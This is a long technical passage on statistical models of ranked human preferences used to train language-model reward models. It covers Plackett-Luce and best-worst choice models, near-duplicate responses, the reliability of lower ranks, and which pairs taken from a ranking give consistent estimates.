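| How the rater answers | A best, D worst | A best, C worst | D best, A worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff | 0.332 | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| Best first, then worst of the rest | 0.305 | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| Worst first, then best of the rest | 0.305 | 0.164 | 0.010 |
| Plackett-Luce ranking, ends only | 0.325 | 0.152 | 0.007 |

The models differ little on common answers. Separating 0.332 from 0.305 by two standard errors would take about 1,200 answers on the same four responses, far more than anyone collects for one prompt. The models differ more on rare answers. A complete reversal is nearly twice as likely under the sequential models as under MaxDiff. A developer with both full rankings and best-worst answers has a good reason to prefer the Plackett-Luce version, because both kinds of data then depend on the same utilities in the same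 way.

### Picking from the top and picking from the bottom

The table's second and fourth rows differ only in how the rater finds the worst of B, C and D after setting A aside. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1. Under Plackett-Luce, D comes last in the order B, C, D with probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38 and in the order C, B, D with probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.23, for a total of 0.61. If the rater picks the worst directly, in proportion to the inverse weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1, D is worst with probability 1/1.75 = 0.57. B, the strongest of the three, comes last with probability 0.10 under Plackett-Luce and 0.14 with inverse weights.

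De Palma and Kilani give a general way to get the chance of being worst from the chances of being best. For three responses, it takes four terms:

$$P(D\text{ worst})=1-P(D\text{ beats }B)-P(D\text{ beats }C)+P(D\text{ best of three}).$$

With these weights, the formula gives 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7, or 0.61 again. The last term adds back the cases that were subtracted twice. For longer lists, the formula extends in the same way to every subset of rivals. It lets a developer use data in which raters named only the worst response, while keeping the Plackett-Luce model.

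Other elimination weights would not remove the mismatch. If we set them so that B, C and D come last as often as they do under Plackett-Luce, they would put B above C 73% of the time once D was eliminated. Under Plackett-Luce, B is above C in only 62.5% of the rankings that end with D. Ragain and Ugander cite a proof by Luce that, for three or more items, building a ranking from the top and building it from the bottom agree only when all rankings are equally likely. De Palma and Kilani similarly prove that, if people's answers come from consistent rankings, Luce's axiom can hold for both best and worst choices only if every item is equally likely to be chosen. Pairs avoid the conflict because picking the better of two responses also identifies the worse.

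The lopsided noise explains the difference. Ranking from the bottom with inverse weights is the same as sorting by scores with a long tail on the low side, where a response occasionally does far worse than usual. This might suit raters who sometimes find a fatal error in an otherwise strong response. The ordinary Plackett-Luce model suits responses that are occasionally far better than usual. Neither assumption is clearly right for language model responses, but a developer who fits the model from the top has chosen the second. Some models, such as the Mallows model described in a later section, don't depend on the direction.

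A rater can also build a ranking through any sequence of best and worst choices. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) traces this idea to a 1968 model by Marley. *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* develops several models of this type and tests two of them on people's stated preferences. Such models would suit an interface that asks for the best of four responses, then the worst, then the better of the remaining two.

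### Near-duplicate responses

Luce's axiom is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It fails when a list contains two responses that are almost the same. Suppose half of all raters want a short answer and half want a detailed one. A is short and B is detailed, so each wins half the time when raters see only those two. Now add a third response, B′, a copy of B with a few words changed. The axiom requires A and B to remain equally popular, and since B′ is as good as B, each of the three should get a third of the choices. But the raters who want a short answer all still pick A, and the others split evenly between B and B′, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline".

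Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to these raters' judgments gives different results for A and B depending on the form of the data. The last row of the table assumes that each rater orders B and B′ at random, because the two are nearly identical.

| What raters report about A, B and B′ | Fitted weight of A, if B has weight 1 | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 1 | 50% |
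| Favourite of the three | 2 | 67% |
| Full ranking of the three | 0.78 | 44% |

When raters name only a favourite, A gains because B and B′ split the vote. With full rankings, A loses slightly because every rater who wants detail places it below both B and B′, and the model counts this as two separate defeats. Only pairwise comparisons give the right answer here. Whole lists carry more information than pairs, but a model that uses them also depends more on the independence assumption.

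The effect can reverse a clear majority. Xu and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Most annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, which were more informative. A reward model trained on pairs, with one answer from each system, correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When annotators instead chose a favourite from lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. If 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's answers and split equally among the three, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. With an equal split, GPT-4 would need more than 75% support for each of its answers to be chosen more often than GPT-3.5's.

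In terms of noisy scores, the problem is that B and B′ share their noise. A rater whose disturbance favours B almost certainly favours B′ too, but the model draws the two disturbances independently. Correlation alone does not invalidate the formula for favourites. De Palma and Kilani show that if the disturbances of all the responses are correlated in one uniform way, each response's chance of being the favourite still has Luce's form. The formula goes wrong when some responses' disturbances are much more strongly correlated than others.

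*Social choice*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, calls such items clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that clones matter for chatbots because two responses to the same prompt may often be very similar. Clones can also distort estimates from pairwise data when raters have different tastes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that if every pair is compared equally often, the standard reward estimate orders responses by their average win rate against all the others. Three copies of one response then count as three opponents, which helps responses that beat it and hurts those that lose to it.

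Procaccia and colleagues tested this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also judged them, playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, art came first. When they gave less weight to responses with more similar neighbours, the rewards stayed roughly the same. The test used a single prompt and simulated judges, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real data. Removing near-duplicates before raters see the list is a simpler precaution and saves reading time.

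A more general solution drops the axiom and lets the other responses on a list affect each choice. Ragain and Ugander built rankings by repeated selection from two such choice models and compared them with Plackett-Luce on sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. The richer models predicted new rankings better overall. They predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and most of their advantage came from lower places.

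## Checking how far down a ranking can be trusted

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that raters take the same care over every choice in a ranking. When they rank four responses, the choice between the last two is therefore treated as being as good a guide to utilities as the choice of first place. Economists and marketing researchers have doubted this since the early 1980s, because the lower ranks in consumer surveys usually look noisier than the top ones. Later work showed that the lower ranks can also look noisier in careful rankings if the analyst assumes the wrong kind of noise. A developer therefore needs more evidence than the standard test provides before discarding the bottom of each list.

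### Coefficients that shrink

Economists call the Plackett-Luce model the rank-ordered logit, or exploded logit. They usually build each item's utility from its features:

$$u_j=b_1x_{j1}+b_2x_{j2}+\dots$$

For a bus service, the features might be the fare and the travel time, and the coefficients $b$ measure how much each one matters. This form also suits ranked responses, because a feature such as length means the same thing for every prompt, even though each prompt has its own responses and a rater may see each response only once.

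The model "explodes" a ranking of four items into three successive choices. If the model is right, then apart from sampling error, fitting it to the first choices alone gives the same coefficients as fitting it to all three, but the estimates are less precise. In practice, the coefficients often move toward zero as the analyst adds lower ranks. The model measures utility relative to noise, so the smaller coefficients appear to reflect noisier choices at those ranks.

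Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this observation to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin, who proposed a pooling test to decide how many ranks to use. The analyst fits the first Q choices twice, once with separate coefficients for each choice and once with shared coefficients, and computes

$$LR=2\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{Q}\ell_k-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\Big),$$

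where $\ell_k$ is the log-likelihood of the kth choices with their own coefficients and $\ell_{\text{pooled}}$ is the log-likelihood of all Q choices with shared ones. If the true coefficients are equal, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (Q − 1)p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of coefficients. A large value means that the lower ranks don't fit the same model as the top ones, and the analyst drops them.

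Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found the same shrinkage in rankings of eight car phones. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) also found that coefficients differed significantly between ranks. They pointed out that letting the coefficients vary means treating a ranking as a series of separate decisions rather than one sorted list.

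### A separate scale for each choice

Hausman and Ruud kept the lower ranks but allowed them to be noisier. Each choice k gets a scale $s_k$, which multiplies all the utilities. In terms of weights, the chance that the rater picks item i from those left is

$$P(i\text{ at choice }k)=\frac{w_i^{\,s_k}}{\sum_{j\text{ left}}w_j^{\,s_k}},\qquad s_1=1.$$

Suppose the remaining items have weights 4, 2 and 1. At a scale of 1, the rater picks the strongest with probability 4/7, or 0.57. Halving the scale replaces the weights with their square roots, 2, 1.41 and 1, and that probability falls to 0.45. At a scale of 0.2, the probability is 0.38, close to the 0.33 of a random pick.

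Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, estimated these scales from interviews with about 300 Stockholm bus commuters. In each of three experiments, people placed nine cards, each describing a bus service, along a metre stick whose ends represented the best and worst possible service.

| Choice | Service levels | Bus stop facilities | Vehicle factors |
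|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Every scale after the first was significantly below 1. A scale of 0.2 corresponds to noise with five times the standard deviation.

Ignoring the change in scale also distorted the estimates of what commuters wanted. Having the bus clean inside and out was worth about a fifth as much as avoiding a 40% fare rise when the model used one scale for all ranks, but about half as much when it used separate scales. Letting every coefficient differ by rank improved the fit significantly again, so the change in scale did not explain all the differences between ranks. People may have considered different features at different points in the ranking, as well as been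 less attentive toward the end.

A pooling test can fail even when the lower ranks are not much noisier than the upper ones. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, analysed how 413 physicians ranked eight forms of life support by how willing they would be to withdraw them. The coefficients for the top four ranks differed from those for the rest (p < 0.0001). But the spread of the coefficients, which should shrink if the later choices are more random, hardly changed (0.81 for the early ranks and 0.77 for the late ones). If physicians valued antibiotics more highly at the later stage, that alone would explain most of the pattern. Allison and Christakis saw little danger in keeping all the ranks in such a case.

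### The same pattern from people who rank carefully

Yan and Yoo showed that coefficients can shrink even when nobody is careless. In their example, three items have utilities of about 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Each person adds random noise to each utility and sorts the totals without error. The noise has the same variance as the Gumbel noise in the Plackett-Luce model but is uniformly distributed, meaning all values between two limits are equally likely.

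Item 1 then comes first in 64 of 96 cases, item 2 in 25 and item 3 in 7. The next table compares the second choices that Plackett-Luce predicts from these shares with the ones these people make.

| Ranked first | Order of the other two | Predicted from first choices | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 above 3 | 78% | 69% |
| Item 2 | 1 above 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Item 3 | 1 above 2 | 72% | 71% |

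The second choices look less decisive than the first, as though people had lost concentration. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to first choices gives utilities of 2.21 and 1.27 for the first two items, relative to the third. The same model fitted to full rankings gives 1.85 and 0.88.

The mismatch arises because Gumbel noise is lopsided, which means a strong item rarely falls to the bottom. Uniform and normal noise are symmetric, so strong items fall to the bottom more often than the model predicts, and the lower ranks look noisier than the top ones. If we instead read these rankings from the bottom up and fit the model to the item in last place, the top ranks look noisier. The model then predicts that item 1 beats item 2 in 78% of the cases where item 3 is last, but the actual figure is again 69%.

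Yan and Yoo then ran simulations with 10,000 samples for each setting. With 500 people ranking the three items under uniform noise, a test at the 5% level rejected equal coefficients in 79% of samples. With Gumbel noise, it rejected them in 5%, the expected rate. In a simulation with five items and normal noise, the estimated scales were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 for the second, third and fourth choices. Another simulation used utilities from a real survey about electricity suppliers to generate 1,195 rankings of four options. The test rejected equal coefficients across all ranks in about 99% of samples or more for each of the four non-Gumbel kinds of noise.

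The scales from Yan and Yoo's simulations are close to some that Bradley and Daly estimated from real data. For the fourth choice, the five-item simulations gave scales from 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the noise, and the bus experiments gave 0.46, 0.49 and 0.79. The bus scales fell further, to about 0.2 by the eighth choice, a depth that Yan and Yoo did not simulate. Bradley and Daly had tested their method on simulated rankings and found that it did not produce the decline by itself. But they drew the disturbances from a Gumbel distribution, so their test could not detect the problem that Yan and Yoo describe.

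The artefact is larger when the differences in utility are small relative to the noise. This is a concern for responses sampled from a single model, which are often close in quality.

### Telling the two explanations apart

One way to separate them is to refit the rankings with another kind of noise. Nair, Bhat and colleagues did this for two surveys in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise (the rank-ordered probit model). In the first survey, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The scales at three of the four lower choices were significantly below 1 at the 10% level with Gumbel noise, but none was with normal noise. In the second, public light bus operators in Hong Kong gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical vehicles, and the shrinkage was much smaller with normal noise but still significant. Normal noise also fitted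 both sets of rankings better.

Nair and colleagues conclude that ranked data may be quite reliable. The Hong Kong result supports a more moderate view, that the usual model exaggerates a real decline in reliability. The result for gaming platforms is weak evidence because 91 rankings may be too few to detect a moderate change in scale. Assuming normal noise can also affect the result. When Nair and colleagues simulated rankings with Gumbel noise and fitted the normal model, the coefficients grew as they added ranks. If the true noise is close to Gumbel, this growth could hide real carelessness, so a developer should also check whether the normal or the Gumbel model fits better.

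Other methods avoid choosing a noise distribution. According to Yan and Yoo, Hausman and Ruud tried an early one in 1987 and found some evidence that their coefficients were stable across ranks. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) develops a more general method, which assumes only that, of any two items, the one with the higher utility is more likely than not to rank above the other. Halving the error of the basic version takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimator. The method also estimates only the ratios between coefficients. It could therefore show that raters care about different features lower in the ranking, but it could not detect a plain increase in noise, which leaves the ratios unchanged.

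Bradley and Daly also found separate evidence that people do become noisier as a task goes on. They studied 234 people who each made about 13 paired choices between train services. By the twelfth and thirteenth choices, the scale, which falls as choices get noisier, was a little over a third of its level at the second. The pairs came in random order after a warm-up pair, so a wrong noise assumption should have affected early and late choices about equally. Replacing a ranking with many separate pairs therefore doesn't remove fatigue.

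Lower ranks aren't always the hardest to judge, however. In *The Apple and Your Eye* (Schechter, 2009), 135 people ranked five kinds of apple by how good they expected them to taste. More of them agreed on the worst apple than on the best, with 59% putting Red Delicious last and 43% putting the favourite, Jonagold, first. In the life-values rankings described earlier, the middle places changed more than last place when people repeated the task. The reliability of a rank may depend as much on how close the items are in quality as on how far down the list they are.

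### When raters differ

Differences between raters can also make the pooling test fail, even if each rater is perfectly consistent, as Allison and Christakis note. In the earlier example of one short answer, A, and two nearly identical detailed answers, B and B′, A gets half of the first choices and B gets a quarter. Everyone who puts B first puts B′ second and A last, so A is the strongest response in the first choices but the weakest in these second choices.

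Raters may also differ in how far down they can rank. Fok, Paap and Van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, model this by assigning raters to hidden classes. A rater in class m ranks the top m items according to their utilities and puts the rest in random order. The chance of a ranking averages over the classes:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K)=\sum_{m}p_m\left[\prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{w_{y_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}w_{y_j}}\right]\frac{1}{(K-m)!},$$

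where $p_m$ is the share of raters in class m. With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, someone who can rank all four responses gives the order A, B, C, D with probability 0.20. Someone who can identify only the top two gives it with probability 0.15, and someone who can identify only the favourite gives it with probability 0.09.

This model keeps the lower ranks from people who can produce them, whereas cutting every list at the same depth discards careful lower ranks along with careless ones. Consumer surveys often collect only one ranking from each person, so researchers must infer the classes from the overall pattern. Raters of language model responses usually judge many lists, so a developer can estimate each rater's reliability more directly.

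### Applying this to ranked responses

The studies above used rankings of consumer goods, transport and medical treatments, so their scales are a poor guide to how quickly raters lose accuracy with long responses. A developer who has human rankings can estimate this from the data. The simplest version uses one feature, a reward model's score $r(x,y)$, so that each choice k has a single coefficient:

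$$u_k(x,y)=b_k\,r(x,y).$$

Dividing $b_k$ by $b_1$ gives the scale. The reward model should be trained on other data, since one trained on the same rankings would already reflect their errors. The reward model may also be worse at telling poor responses apart than good ones, which would lower the later coefficients even if the raters were accurate. Using two different reward models, or adding features such as length and the number of factual errors, helps reveal this problem.

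It is best to fit lists of different lengths separately, because choosing second from four responses is a different task from choosing second from ten. Several hundred lists are a sensible minimum. In Yan and Yoo's three-item simulations with Gumbel noise, the estimated scale for the second choice had a standard deviation of 0.35 with 100 rankings and 0.14 with 500. The error estimates should also allow for the same person ranking many lists. Ordinary software can fit the model. Allison and Christakis point out that its formula is also used in survival analysis, and Stata's *cmrologit* command fits it directly, with options for unranked items and for reversing the order.

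The size and direction of any change matter more than whether the pooling test rejects, because in a large dataset the test detects trivial differences. If the later coefficients are clearly smaller, the next step is to refit with normal noise and also from the bottom up. Shrinkage from both ends suggests that the noise assumption is at least partly responsible. If raters were guessing at the bottom, the coefficients in the bottom-up fit would grow toward the top. Mild carelessness can still produce shrinkage in both directions, so this comparison detects only severe carelessness.

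Asking raters to judge the same responses again gives more direct evidence. A few days after the ranking, the developer can show raters the bottom two responses from some of their lists, and the top two from others, as separate pairs. The bottom and top pairs should have similar gaps in reward score, because raters reverse close pairs more often at any rank. If raters still reverse the bottom pairs more often, the lower ranks are less reliable for a reason other than closeness. If they reverse both equally often, shrinking coefficients are not a good reason to discard the lower ranks.

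At the reading speed given earlier, 100 pairs of each kind with 500-token responses would take about 13 hours of rater time. If raters repeat about 70% of their choices, a sample this size can reliably detect only differences of nearly 20 percentage points or more. That is just enough to distinguish a 70% repeat rate from the 50% expected from guessing, so detecting a smaller decline takes more pairs.

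If the order of the lower ranks is close to random, it makes sense to truncate the ranking by keeping the top k choices and using the earlier formula for top-k rankings, which leaves the other responses in the denominators. Truncation may help training even when raters are careful, because the lower ranks also do harm when the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. In Nair and colleagues' simulations, adding ranks made the Gumbel model worse at predicting first choices whenever the true noise had another shape. A later section describes an experiment in which training on the top two places worked better than training on longer rankings.

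If the lower ranks are noisier but still informative, down-weighting them is better. The estimated scales fit directly into the Plackett-Luce version of DPO:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k\beta h(y_k)}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_k\beta h(y_j)}}.$$

With scales of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for a list of four, the first training step pushes B up by 0.08 instead of 0.42 and D down by 0.67 instead of 1.08. The push on A stays at 0.75. Multiplying the later terms of the loss by 0.5 would change this first step in the same way, but the noisy choices would still count as evidence that the responses were close in quality. Putting the scale inside the formula accounts for the noise in those choices, so they no longer make the utilities more similar.

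## Working out what is lost when a ranking is cut to pairs

Keeping only the best-worst pair from a ranking reduces precision, because the developer discards the other comparisons. It also introduces bias, because which pair is kept depends on the ranking itself. Collecting more best-worst pairs restores precision but doesn't remove the bias, so the estimated utilities converge to the wrong values.

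Statisticians have worked out which sets of pairs avoid this bias, and the best-worst pair alone does not. The effect of using only that pair depends mainly on how much the responses differ in quality. With a few responses of similar quality, the pair keeps most of the information and the bias is close to a simple change of scale. More information is lost and the bias is larger when quality varies widely.

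### Why the surviving pairs look too decisive

Suppose a rater ranks three responses, A, B and C, with weights a, b and c, and makes each choice with Plackett-Luce chances. A and B form the best-worst pair only when C comes between them, so only two rankings matter:

$$P(A,C,B)=\frac{a}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{c}{b+c},\qquad P(B,C,A)=\frac{b}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{c}{a+c}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the odds that A is on top in the pairs that survive:

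$$\frac{P(A,C,B)}{P(B,C,A)}=\frac{a\,(a+c)}{b\,(b+c)}.$$

In a direct comparison, the odds would be a/b. The extra factor, (a + c)/(b + c), is above 1 whenever A is the stronger response, because C has to beat whichever of the two comes last, and C beats the weaker one more often. A's wins over B are therefore more likely to be kept than B's wins over A.

If a is 4 and b is 1, the true odds are 4. The next table gives the odds in the surviving pairs for three values of c.

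| Weight of C | How often A and B are the best-worst pair | Odds that A is on top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 43% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 29% | 5.1 |

The developer can't correct for this from the pair alone, because C is no longer in the data. A reward model learns from many prompts, and the same true gap looks larger on some prompts than on others, depending on responses missing from its training set.

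The earlier example of four responses with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 shows a larger and less even distortion.

| Pair | Share of lists where it is the best-worst pair | True odds | Odds in the surviving pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 33% | 8 | 46.5 |
| A and C | 16% | 4 | 19.1 |
| B and D | 19% | 4 | 9.1 |
| A and B | 7% | 2 | 5.5 |
| B and C | 11% | 2 | 3.6 |
| C and D | 14% | 2 | 2.5 |

The stronger response still comes out ahead in every pair, so the bias doesn't reverse the order here. But the surviving pairs make the gap at the top look much wider than the gap at the bottom, even though A and B, B and C, and C and D are equally far apart in utility. If raters instead worked up from the worst response, eliminating each response with probability proportional to the inverse of its weight, the gap at the bottom would be exaggerated most.

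### When a change of scale repairs the bias

Under the MaxDiff model, the chance of a best-worst answer is proportional to the ratio of the two weights. The odds between A on top and D on top are then

$$\frac{w_A/w_D}{w_D/w_A}=\left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^2,$$

which is 64 in the example. The log-odds are exactly twice the difference in utilities, whatever else was on the list. A developer who trusts this model can fit the Bradley-Terry model to best-worst pairs and halve the resulting utilities, or double β inside the DPO loss. The sequential model, in which the rater picks the best and then the worst of the rest, doesn't have this property. It gives odds of 32 in the example, and the amount of stretching depends on the other responses.

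Plackett-Luce comes close to a uniform stretch when all the responses to a prompt are nearly equal in quality. For a list of K such responses, the log-odds in the best-worst pairs are approximately

$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{K-1}\right)(u_A-u_B).$$

The multiplier is 1.5 for three responses, 1.83 for four and 2.83 for ten. A uniform stretch probably does little harm in DPO, because developers usually choose β by trial and the best setting compensates for it. Stretching is more of a problem when a dataset mixes lists of different lengths, since pairs from lists of ten are stretched about one and a half times as much as pairs from lists of four.

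These calculations assume that a rater might rank the same responses differently on another occasion. A reward model normally gives them the same scores every time, so there are no odds to distort. But its scores can still differ from what people prefer, and picking the highest and lowest scores tends to select responses that it has overrated at the top and underrated at the bottom.

### Which sets of pairs give consistent estimates

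Rank-breaking turns a ranking into pairs and treats them as independent comparisons. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied which versions give a consistent estimator under the Plackett-Luce model, one whose estimates approach the true weights as rankings accumulate. They describe each version by the positions it compares, such as first against last. They require the odds in the kept pairs to equal the ratio of the weights for every two items. The best-worst pair fails this test, as the tables above show.

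Keeping every pair passes the test, because it doesn't select pairs by rank and the Plackett-Luce odds for a pair don't depend on the rest of the list. Comparing the top response with each of the others also passes. A and D are then compared only when one of them comes first. The probability is 8/15 for A and 1/15 for D, so the odds are 8 to 1, as they should be. The same reasoning applies to each later choice from the remaining responses.

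The next table applies several schemes to the four-response example, in which the true odds of A over D are 8.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Consistent under Plackett-Luce? | Odds of A over D in the data |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Yes | 8 |
| Best against each of the others | Yes | 8 |
| Each response against the next one down | No | 3.2 |
| Best and worst against all the others | No | 9.5 |
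| Worst against each of the others | No | 23.8 |
| Best against worst only | No | 46.5 |

Comparing only neighbours errs in the other direction, because A and D tend to be neighbours in rankings where A did unusually badly or D unusually well. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this scheme is consistent only if all the weights are equal. In their simulations with ten items, it also had a larger error than keeping all pairs.

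Zhao and Xia (2018) show in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* that, for full rankings, a pairwise scheme is consistent under Plackett-Luce if and only if it compares each position either with all the positions below it, at equal weight, or with none of them. The weight can differ between positions, so a developer may, for example, count the comparisons won by the top response twice as heavily as those won by the second.

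In their proof, Zhao and Xia suppose that a scheme breaking the rule is consistent, then subtract from it a combination of schemes that follow the rule. This leaves only the best-worst pair, the comparison of first against last, which they show is inconsistent by itself.

The rule depends on the shape of the noise. For a class of models with symmetric noise that includes the normal distribution, Zhao and Xia prove that keeping all pairs at equal weight is the only consistent choice. The developer also has to replace the logistic function with the pairwise probabilities for that noise. Comparing the best response with each of the others is therefore safe only if something close to Plackett-Luce is true. The doubts raised in the previous section about the Gumbel noise behind that model are a reason to keep all pairs.

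### Why all pairs can fail for partial rankings

A full ranking always gives every pair, but the pairs a developer can read off a partial ranking depend on the rater's answer. A best-worst answer about four responses leaves out the middle pair, and the rater's judgments determine which two responses are in it. This is the same kind of selection as before, but much milder. The other five pairs give odds of 9.5 for A over D, compared with 46.5 from the best-worst pair alone, and odds between 2.0 and 2.2 for the three pairs whose true odds are 2.

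Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, extend the rule to partial rankings using *separators*. A separator is an item that divides the rest into those known to be above it and those known to be below it, with at least one below. The consistent method compares each separator with every item below it, at equal weight, and ignores all other pairs.

In one example, a user ranks six items so that *a* comes first, *b*, *c* and *d* follow in a partly known order, and *e* and *f* come fifth and sixth. The developer could extract thirteen pairs from this ranking. Only *a* and *e* are separators, so the consistent method keeps six pairs: the five that *a* wins and the one in which *e* beats *f*. In a best-worst answer about four responses, the only separator is the best response, so the method keeps its three wins and drops the two pairs in which the middle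 responses beat D, the worst response.

A ranking of the top few responses doesn't have this problem. Each ranked response is a separator, so the rule allows every pair that the developer can read off. The problem arises when the rater places a response below others without ordering the ones above it, for example by naming only the best and worst responses, or only the third-best.

For such answers, the full likelihood is also consistent, but it can be slow to compute. If a user reports only which item came in position p, the likelihood sums over all (p − 1)! orders of the items above it. A best-worst answer about four responses leaves only two possible orders of the middle items, so computing time is no reason to break it into pairs. With ten responses, the middle eight have 40,320 possible orders, but the formula given earlier for the chance of being worst needs far fewer terms.

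### Pairs from one ranking depend on each other

A rater who has placed A above B and B above C has also placed A above C, so the third comparison isn't a new judgment. If the rater overlooks an error in A, all of A's comparisons may be wrong for the same reason.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons with no response in common are independent, so a ranking of ten responses contains five independent comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this independence but warns that it may be an artefact of the model. If a list contained several copies of the same two items, a person would be unlikely to judge each pair of copies separately.

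Dependence between pairs from the same list does not by itself bias the estimates. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that fitting all pairs as if they were independent chooses utilities that make each item's expected rank, averaged over its lists, match its observed average rank. Those averages are right whether or not the comparisons within a list are correlated. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that, for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, both the Plackett-Luce likelihood and the all-pairs method converge to the true reward, but the likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples.

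Treating the pairs from one ranking as independent makes the data look more informative than they are. For four responses of nearly equal quality, the six pairs from a Plackett-Luce ranking determine the utilities about as precisely as 3.6 independent comparisons would. Standard errors computed this way are about 23% too small.

Dependence can also disrupt the training of a large reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training judgments too closely and predicting new ones less well. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so it can contribute to eight separate updates in one pass.

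Their solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together and average the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in the ranking. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model processes each response once and reuses its score in every pair. For a list of nine, that means nine passes through the model instead of 36.

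Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. But it may go too far, because longer rankings contain more information. With Plackett-Luce noise and responses of nearly equal quality, the most precise weighting of all-pairs losses gives a list of nine responses three times the weight of a list of four. Summing the pairs without averaging gives it six times the weight, and InstructGPT's average gives both lists the same weight. If raters' mistakes are more correlated within a list than Plackett-Luce allows, the best ratio is below three.

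### How much precision each record keeps

The next table extends the calculation to other ways of recording a list. For each, it gives the number of independent comparisons between two randomly chosen responses from the list that would determine the utilities equally well. The figures assume that the responses are nearly equal in quality, that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, and that the developer corrects the best-worst pair for its stretch.

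| What the developer uses | List of 4 | List of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite, chosen from the whole list | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Best-worst pair | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Best-worst answer, with the others known to lie between | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| All pairs at equal weight | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce likelihood | 3.8 | 14.1 |

The best-worst pair keeps a surprisingly large share of a ranking's information, 88% for a ranking of four and 57% for a ranking of ten. Responses at opposite ends of a ranking tend to differ more than two picked at random, so comparing them gives a less noisy result.

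The result is quite different when the responses are far apart. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the pair keeps only about 36% of the total information in the full ranking, even with an exact correction for selection. The stronger response nearly always wins such a pair, so we learn little from the outcome. A best-worst answer keeps about 86%, because it also shows which responses the rater put at neither end. A developer who stores only the pair loses the record that B and C were on the list and came between A and D, which accounts for much of the lost information.

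Using the full likelihood instead of all pairs gains little for short lists. Han and Xu also found in simulations that the all-pairs method had only a slightly larger standard deviation. Khetan and Oh recover part of the difference by dividing the weight of each position's comparisons by the number of items below it. In a list of four, the comparisons won by the first, second and third responses get weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which raises the value of the pairs from 3.6 to 3.7. In their simulations where users ranked only the top few of 128 items, pairs weighted this way were as accurate as the full likelihood.

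Several studies confirm that estimates become more precise as raters rank more places. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated 100 rankings of ten items and found that the error fell with each additional place they used, with statistically significant gains up to the seventh. In Khetan and Oh's simulations, the squared error was inversely proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of separators in each answer, so ranking twice as many places was about as useful as recruiting twice as many users. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) proves that, to find the best item, an algorithm that observes the top m places needs about 1/m as many answers as one that observes only the winner.

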